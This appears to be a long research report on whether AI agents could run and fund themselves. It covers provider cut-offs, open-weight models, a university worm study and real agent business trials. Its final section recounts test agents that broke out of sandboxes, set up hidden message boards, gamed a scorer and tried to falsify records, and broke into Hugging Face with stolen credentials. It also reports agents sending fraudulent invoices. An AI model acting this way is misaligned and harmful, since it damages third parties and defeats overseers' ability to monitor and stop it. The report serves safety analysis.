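At $50 a day of inference per agent, that would have been enough for about 570 agents. METR gives three reasons for missing it. The organisation runs large evaluations, so heavy use and odd error messages seemed normal. Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. And METR was not paying, so it had no bill to notice, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

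People committed the theft, and METR says its account concerns external attackers rather than agents in its evaluations. The theft is therefore not evidence that an agent would or could steal a key. It does show that improper use of an account can continue for weeks, even at an organisation that works on AI misuse. Most customers pay for what they use and would have noticed a bill of that size sooner.

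The owner of stolen credentials can also revoke them. When METR traced the extra usage, it replaced the exposed credentials and informed the provider. An agent that depended on the key would have lost access to its model at that moment. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys, and shortened the life of its credentials. In May it learned that other attackers, or possibly the same ones, were probing its systems, perhaps to gain access to the leading models. METR found no sign that they had obtained any private data.

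### Two models offline overnight

An honest customer who pays on time can also lose access to a model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive under export-control powers. The directive suspended access to the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that evening.

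Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and that other public models could do what officials had seen Fable do, but it complied. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic announced this on 30 June, with access returning from the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The models had been unavailable for about nineteen days.

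If an agent had been running on Fable 5 that evening, its next request would have failed. An owner who was watching could have switched it to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. If nobody was watching and the agent's harness had no other model to call, the agent would have stopped.

The government and Anthropic did not have to identify any agents to produce this effect. But such a general cut-off is very disruptive, because Anthropic said the affected model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

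The order also applied to only two Anthropic models. The company's other models and its competitors' models remained on sale. An agent that had access to a slightly weaker model, and could manage with it, would have lost some ability but kept running.

### How good the open-weight substitutes are

Open-weight models are the usual answer to the risk of losing a provider. In early 2026, these models were still bad at long tasks, which was one reason to expect little harm from self-spreading agents that year, but that reason is now much weaker.

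Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For hacking, the gap is a little longer but has been shrinking. In July, AISI published tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on specific security skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). In AISI's internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

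Other estimates are longer. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, puts the gap on benchmarks at about eight months. It also measured how long open-weight models took to match the first AI system of any kind to reach a given level. For finding and confirming flaws, the delays were 10 to 14 months. These are upper bounds and include time before the first system was public. Closed models that anyone could use were seven to nine months behind that system. The relevant comparison for an agent is with models it could otherwise have rented, so the shorter estimates are more useful here.

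Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena in November 2026, based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT Home. Agent Arena ranks agents using records of real users' work with them, including the users' corrections and complaints. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

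Installing software and maintaining a host are largely command-line work, so this is direct evidence that an open-weight model could do both. It is weaker evidence that the model could do them unattended, because the people in those 17,500 sessions were there to correct the agent when it went wrong. An unattended agent would have to notice its own mistakes.

After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company tried to have commercial models analyse material from the attack. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the models refused, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to do this, but an agent would have to find both.

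### What they need to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, and 问舟 puts a heavily compressed version at about 1.4 terabytes. A powerful data-centre chip of the kind used in many of these experiments has 80 gigabytes of memory. To hold even the compressed weights takes:

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

A practical system would need more memory, because the model also needs room for the text it is working on. The model uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, so it is faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. But different tokens use different weights, so the machine still has to keep all of them available.

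Even Moonshot, the company that made the model, has struggled to get enough computing power. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the previous version, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. K3 is the same size as the newer model, and Martindale (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that serving K3 at scale takes substantial hardware.

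An agent is therefore unlikely to run the best open-weight models on a cheap host, and if it calls them through an API, it depends on a provider again. Smaller models need less hardware. One of the Qwen models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' experiment ran on a single data-centre chip. To avoid depending on a model provider, an agent has to use either a weaker model or a much larger and more conspicuous set of machines.

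### Who can withdraw an open-weight model

Nobody can reliably take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their release irreversible. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the report considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a corrected version, whereas a closed model's developer can change it for all customers at once.

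The developer's main opportunity to hinder such agents comes before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. That could make the model less useful to an agent that planned to break into other machines, but it would do little to hinder one that rented a host and paid its bills, which takes only ordinary skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that people can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, so refusals are a less durable protection than removing the data.

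Even so, any particular agent still uses the weights on somebody's hardware, and the owner can switch it off.

### A worm that ran on captured machines

An agent might get access to a model by taking over hardware that can run one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Toronto, tested this in a closed laboratory network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they describe a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by repairing the flaws those attacks rely on. This worm examines each machine, plans an attack for it, and tries a different one if that fails.

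In the researchers' design, the worm also runs its own model, which it installs on captured machines that have a suitable graphics chip. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their requests to one of these machines and can switch to another if it goes down. The model was from 2025, fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and had no special training for the task.

The test network imitated a small company's, with 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and the software of simple connected devices. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started with one copy of the worm on one machine and lasted seven days, with no human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines (about 70% of the network) and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (about 62%). The longest chains of copies reached a seventh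 generation.

The worm gained full control in 44% of its attempts. When it failed, the model had usually chosen a sensible approach but made errors in the code. Other copies could try again, which made up for these failures. Three extra machines had flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The worm used published security notices to attack them and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, so a model's outdated training data does little to prevent such attacks.

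In the 15 main runs, every copy of the worm got its inference from a shared pool that the researchers provided, not from captured machines, because the team had only 30 graphics chips and wanted to run several networks at once. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model on machines with chips attached. It set up a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Both parts of the design therefore worked separately, but the study did not run them together for a week. The researchers acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have on captured chips alone.

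The network was also easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one usable flaw in every machine, so the worm never had to search for a vulnerable one. They installed no security software, and nobody defended the network. Five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip. On a network with none, the worm would have gained more places to run but no more capacity for inference.

People also did much of the engineering. The model kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers wrote special tools for this, with which it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had captured. The study is good evidence that a small open-weight model can run a worm inside a harness built by experts. It provides much less evidence about whether a model could build such a worm unaided, or would start one.

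Guan and colleagues rightly conclude that a provider's refusals and usage limits are irrelevant to a worm like this, because it has no provider. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, an ability the researchers deliberately left out. It lists ordinary measures that would still interrupt the spread: dividing up a network, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and repairing known flaws.

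An agent that takes over machines no longer depends on one supplier, so no single company can shut it down. But the owner of every machine it takes over has a reason to remove it and the legal right to do so.

### Who could cut an agent off

An agent that rents a host and calls a remote model depends on at least four kinds of company, each of which sees part of what the agent does.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Where their power ends |
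|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The customer's account, how hard the machine is working and which addresses it contacts | Suspend the machine or close the account | At their own machines |
| Model provider | Every prompt and every response | Refuse requests, limit use or cancel the account | At the models they serve |
| Payment service | Who pays whom, when and how much | Block a payment or freeze a balance | At money already spent and payments made some other way |
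| Network operator | Where traffic goes and how much there is, but seldom its contents | Block a connection or isolate a machine | At the edge of their network |

The host has the most direct control. Even if an agent fully controls its own virtual machine, the host runs the computer underneath and can switch the virtual machine off without the agent's cooperation. The Toronto team relied on the same principle for safety. Their worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so they could not trust any restriction inside the machines it controlled, and they put the restrictions in the layer below. But shutting down one machine does not stop a copy hosted by another company.

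The model provider is best placed to observe an agent because it receives every prompt, and it can simultaneously stop all the copies that use its models. But if the agent uses an open-weight model, blocking it may only make it switch to a competitor that offers the same model.

Payment services know the least about what an agent is doing, and their actions take longer to have an effect. For example, an agent that has paid for a month's hosting in advance keeps its host until the month ends. The thieves who used METR's key were spending free credits, so there was no payment to block. Banks also have no control over cryptocurrency that the agent holds directly.

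How much a network operator can do to stop an agent depends on the kind of agent. An internet provider that carries an agent's requests to a model API sees encrypted traffic going to an address that many legitimate customers also use, so blocking the address would cut them all off. The people who run a company's internal network can do much more, because they know which machines should be communicating with each other and can isolate one that behaves strangely. A worm on captured machines has no model provider and pays no bills, so they and the machines' owners are the main defence against it.

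Because an agent needs all of these services, losing any one of them can stop it. Suppose that each of the four has a 5% chance of cutting the agent off in any month, and that the agent cannot replace what it loses. Its chance of lasting six months is then:

0.95^(4 × 6) = 0.95^24 ≈ 29%

Without the model provider, only three parties could cut the agent off, and its chance of lasting six months would rise to 0.95^18, or about 40%. The difference is larger if the provider is much more vigilant than the rest. If the provider has a 20% chance of cutting the agent off each month and the others have 5% each, the agent has about a 10% chance of lasting six months, compared with 40% without a provider. These percentages are invented, and an agent that could find replacements would do better in every case. In this example, though, escaping the provider helps the agent that much only if the provider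 is actually looking for it.

At present, none of the four companies has all the records, and each has little reason to seek the others' as long as the customer keeps paying and nobody complains about the account.

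## Can an agent pay its costs and keep working?

An agent with nobody behind it keeps its host and its model only while it can pay for them. This is the break-even condition from Qu and colleagues, described earlier:

E[R] ≥ C_op

An agent's expected revenue, E[R], has to cover its total operating costs, C_op. Several companies have given agents real money and published the results, which now allow rough estimates of both.

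### The daily bill

An ordinary host is cheap, so inference is usually the largest cost. It depends mainly on how often the harness calls the model and how much text it sends each time:

daily cost = calls × (prompt tokens × prompt price + reply tokens × reply price)

LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, at $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million reply tokens. If each reply is 500 tokens long, the daily bill is:

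| Calls a day | Prompts of 20,000 tokens | Prompts of 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (OpenClaw's default heartbeat) | $5.40 | $48.60 |
| 1,000 | $112.50 | $1,012.50 |

Prompts also get longer as the agent's history builds up. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the first 100 steps of a session use about 5 million prompt tokens and cost $25. The first 200 steps use about 20 million and cost $100. A harness can reduce this cost by shortening the history, but the agent then loses some detail.

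One documented agent used far more. Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run real businesses, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The agent made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million prompt tokens, or about 284,000 for each tool call. At the Opus 4.6 price, the prompts alone would have cost:

320.7 × $5 ≈ $1,604

The actual bill was probably much lower. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gives the total loss as $447, of which $99.50 came out of the agent's balance. If the remaining $347.50 went to inference, the agent paid a little over $1 per million prompt tokens. Providers commonly discount text they have recently processed, which could explain much of the difference.

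In a second trial, seven agents spent about $2,800 on inference in 72 hours, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). That is about $133 per agent per day, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time.

An agent can run for much less on a cheaper model. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, or $24 a day. But a cheap model that fails often can still be expensive, because customers generally pay only for finished work. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives an average cost of $1,574.90 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting on a test of 30 Android programming tasks, of which it solved 40%. That comes to about $52 per attempt but $131 per success. GPT-6 Astra solved only 28%, but Android Developers put its cost at $375.70, which comes to about $45 per success.

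### A simulated vending machine

Agents have done best financially in simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built Vending-Bench to test whether a model could run a small business for a long time. The Decoder reported that each run of the first version involved about 2,000 interactions and took five to ten hours. Some agents outperformed humans, while others began producing conspiracy theories. Andon Labs concluded that models lacked long-term coherence.

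Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, with no human help. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, and handle late deliveries and refund demands. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

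By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, finished with $8,314. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance.

The results are good evidence that models have become more coherent. Andon Labs found that the best ones kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. But that year takes only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which OpenClaw's heartbeat would produce in two to four months. The simulation also supplies a machine, a location and passing customers, while agents running real businesses have struggled most to find customers.

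### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent had better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. Sales grew, the shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

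People still did a lot of the work, including stocking the shelves, approving every purchase and rescuing the agents from what Anthropic called "sticky situations" with customers. Andon Labs installed vending machines in other companies' offices, where its staff could also help with ordering and restocking for a fee (*Safety Report August 2025*). The agents were also easy to exploit. One machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away all the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

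Andon Labs' larger shops have done worse. In April 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor tables. Human baristas served the customers. Within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

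Set-up costs could explain that first month's results, but not those seven months after opening. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Even without rent or wages to pay, an agent would have struggled on that income.

Slashdot reported that Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude agent called Luna, was also losing money in September. Luna had a budget of $100,000, according to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026), so it could absorb losses that would have stopped an agent funded only by its own earnings.

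### Online businesses

Software is poorly suited to running a café, so online trials are a fairer test of whether an agent can support itself. In Bottleneck Labs' first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol began with an app that had 61 users. It spent $99.50 on testers to raise that number, and ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

The seven agents in the second trial each had a computer, $300 and instructions to make as much money as they could. They made 27,053 tool calls, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. People had set up the agents' bank accounts, email and payment services, and intervened when agents misbehaved.

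Andon Labs published the most recent of these trials, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in December 2026. Three leading models each devised and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

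| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. The agents were meant to work without human help, but Astra asked for help 21 times. Neon itself did tasks that the other two passed to a person.

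Fable sold documents such as energy-code reports for builders and programmes for funerals. Its businesses took in about $44 a day each and spent roughly $2.45 for every dollar of revenue. Those figures leave out the cost of inference, which averaged $133 a day for Bottleneck Labs' agents. At that rate, Fable's businesses would have lost money even if their advertising had been free.

They were closer to covering their other costs. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in:

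$698 × (4 ÷ 1.7) ≈ $1,642

Fable's businesses spent about $1,711, so they would have come within $70 of breaking even, excluding inference costs, if serving the extra customers had cost nothing. This rough estimate, based on 11 sales, fits Andon Labs' conclusion that models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The businesses ran for only three days, and few human businesses make a profit that quickly.

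### Freelance work and agents that fund themselves

Freelance work might suit an agent better, because the customer defines the job. Qu and colleagues cite two benchmarks of paid work, $OneMillion-Bench and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in areas such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. They take these benchmarks to show that agents can earn enough on a range of tasks to cover their running costs.

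That is weaker than it sounds, as Qu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Someone else chooses the tasks in a benchmark, whereas an agent working freelance has to find clients, persuade them to hire it and get paid. Some websites also ban automated accounts, so an agent may lose its account and its client reviews with it.

One agent reportedly earned $200 in a week from blog posts, or about $29 a day. That would cover a model costing $24 a day and leave $5 for everything else, but it would fall far short of the bills in Bottleneck Labs' trials. The $200 figure is also weak evidence because it comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder. Automaton's thousands of registrations, described earlier, are no better evidence of income.

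There appears to be no audited record of an agent that paid for its own host and model from customer payments. Such an agent might have reasons to stay quiet, but a company that had built one would have strong reasons to publish its accounts.

### Competing with everyone else's agents

Sceptics can explain these results with the earlier argument that competition from supervised agents pushes pay down towards running costs. A company that rents the same models can put a hundred agents on any profitable kind of work, with staff to correct them and a reputation that reassures customers.

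On this argument, making money depends on being more capable than competitors. Somebody with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become rich, but a business built on it today would lose to rivals with current models. An independent agent would usually be at a disadvantage, particularly if it had to use a weaker model to avoid being cut off.

Suppose a job takes $10 of inference whether a company or an AI agent does it. The company gets paid for nearly every job, but the agent goes unpaid for one in four because clients distrust it or websites close its account. The agent therefore spends $10 ÷ 0.75, or $13.33, on inference for each job it gets paid for. If competition lowers the price to $11, the company makes about $1 a job and the agent loses $2.33 per paid job.

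In a version of Andon Labs' vending simulation with several machines at the same location, models competed on price. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the agents agree on a minimum price, and soon sold below it (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)). An agent can't always escape price competition by using a better model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the price of Fable 5.2 already isn't justified for many tasks.

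Despite this argument, some agents could probably earn enough to cover their costs. People with the same tools as large companies still make money in small markets that the companies ignore. An agent also needs no wages and has no shareholders to pay. If it costs $24 a day to run, it could keep going by doing work that brings in $25 a day, which hardly any company would compete for.

Very low pay is risky, though, because Qu and colleagues' condition concerns an average. An agent that starts with $300 and gains or loses $50 each day with equal probability breaks even on average, but it has about a 28% chance of running out of money within 30 days and about a 75% chance within a year. A company can cover a bad month from its reserves, but an agent with no sponsor has to stop when its money runs out.

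The competition argument is weaker for fraud, because fraud victims aren't choosing the cheapest supplier. Qu and colleagues expect crime to tempt an agent told to maximise revenue. They think good alignment training would make a model less likely to choose crime but would not rule it out.

In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, two agents sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. This is some evidence that agents may be tempted to make money dishonestly, but little evidence of how much they would earn, because the company stopped them and cancelled every invoice after recipients complained. The complaints suggest a risk that honest work doesn't carry. People harmed by an agent have a reason to report it, and each report makes the agent more likely to lose an account it needs.

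### Why long runs go wrong

An agent that can pay its bills this month also has to avoid ruining itself next month. Small errors matter more in a long run because there are more chances to make them. If an agent makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 steps, its chance of getting through a day of 1,129 tool calls, like that of GPT-5.6 Sol, is:

0.999^1,129 ≈ 32%

Most mistakes are not fatal, so it matters a lot how quickly someone notices them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each day of writing something false and important in its notes. If a person checks the notes every evening, the agent rarely works from a false note for more than a day. If nobody checks and the agent never finds the errors itself, the chance that its notes contain at least one such error after 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

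Notes that were true when an agent wrote them can also become misleading, or the agent may not consult them. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs staff member told the Associated Press that Mona forgot past orders once they had dropped out of its context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote a lateness policy for its shop and then forgot it. When reminded, Luna applied the policy to an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out.

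Some failures come from problems the agent isn't monitoring. During GPT-5.6 Sol's day with the app, the web browser used up the computer's memory. The machine eventually restarted, and the agent lost three hours. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the records that the agent had noticed the problem.

In Anthropic's shop, people corrected several of the agents' mistakes. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

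A second agent was a poor substitute for these corrections. Anthropic appointed one as Claudius's manager to impose financial discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this to both agents using the same model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. Sometimes the two spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Written procedures helped more, especially one that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. An agent could write procedures for itself, but in this case people identified the problems and chose the remedy.

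Agents can also stop making progress. One of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours. Sleeping saves money on inference, so it can be sensible for an agent with little money, but the agent still has to pay for its host. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system but spent several hours farming potatoes after a setback, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

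### How long a task models can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks a model can finish. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that the 50% horizon is the time people need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of solving. It does not measure how long the model itself runs.

The horizon has grown quickly. In early 2026 it was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR updated its measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

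Going from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours) takes about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at that rate. Such extrapolations are uncertain. Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

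Even a horizon of a year would not mean that an agent could run indefinitely. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail. In a test, a failure doesn't affect the next attempt, which starts with a clean computer and the same instructions. An agent supporting itself starts each day with whatever money, notes and damaged files are left from the day before. It also has to decide, without a task description, what to do next and when to give up on a business that isn't working.

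Those decisions call for judgement, and models are still weak at it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

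On the other hand, an agent may not need to complete long tasks to stay in business. It could do many small jobs and clear its context after each one, so that a failed job would cost it a few dollars rather than end the run. It would still have to keep its money, its accounts and reliable notes from one job to the next. Nobody appears to have published a run of even a month in which an agent paid all its bills with money from customers and without human intervention.

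## What agents did outside their limits in 2026

Companies, a government institute or private users had started the agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 and were paying their running costs. Some of these agents got out of closed test environments, broke into other organisations' computers and worked there for days before the responsible company noticed. The incidents are the best evidence so far of what agents do on real systems when no person is directing each step, although nobody planned them as experiments.

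In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut sorted incidents in which agents exceeded their limits into four types. An agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no permission to use, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. In a full escape, roughly speaking, it keeps running where the people responsible for it can no longer stop it. In insider infiltration, it gains control from within the organisation where it works. Sourbut wrote that only breaking in and breaking out had happened. An agent that ran itself in the strongest sense, against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, would have fully escaped.

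### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. OpenAI ran the models on its own systems. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and to work with other agents. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

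Many of the tasks probably had no solution. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents later discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for another way to pass. On July 8, some of them found that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, which became a message board.

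OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

To pass the test, the agents had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful attack. Within hours they had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to also check how they got each flag. They tried to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions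 or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack gained them nothing.

On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, and in under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also took over a machine that a customer was renting from a cloud company and stored files in someone else's account at another company. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

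### What the agents managed by themselves

An agent that ran itself would need a host, accounts and a way to preserve its notes. The July agents obtained an outside machine and full control of the customer's environment on it. They had less success with accounts. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that tried to register with Hugging Face, some of which the site rejected as bots. OpenAI said it had observed no successful registrations. The agents relied on other people's credentials, which the owners could cancel.

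The agents were much better at preserving knowledge. The agent that started the message board had little of its budget left when a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of findings. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents into teams, which tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, mislead the scorer or alter the records of their own work. Agents also adopted conventions from each other. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and a group that found the board after July 13 picked up the practice from the messages there.

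Useful notes spread from agent to agent and outlasted the agents that wrote them, which resembles the inheritance through text that eggsyntax expects among API-only agents. But OpenAI launched every new agent, so none of them had to find the money or computing power for a successor. The incident is therefore evidence that knowledge can accumulate in a population of agents, but not that the population can sustain itself.

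Erasing the notes was also a weak remedy. Agents had built an earlier board in May, which OpenAI wiped on July 6 when it rebuilt the package service. Two days later there was a new one. No text survived the wipe, so leftover notes can't explain the new board. The research model had probably acquired the habit in training, since OpenAI trained it during the period when the first board existed and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

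The agents showed little attachment to their own survival. Some of their experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, and agents volunteered for them because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed that it should end its run early, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero." This counts against the idea that capable agents will try to keep themselves running by default. It is less reassuring about a population that copies itself, since an agent that sacrifices itself for its copies can still spread through them.

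Objections from individual agents did little to stop the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. A few refused. One agent asked the others whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that thought about alerting a human, and none that tried.

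When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that its customers get, the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These preliminary experiments suggest that the July agents behaved much worse than the same models would in an ordinary product. An agent that ran itself would supply its own harness and instructions, so it would have this protection only if its files happened to contain something similar.

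### How long it took to stop them

OpenAI had several earlier chances to realise what was happening. The dates below come from its technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
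| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 13 | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It shut the remaining agents out, and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
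| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
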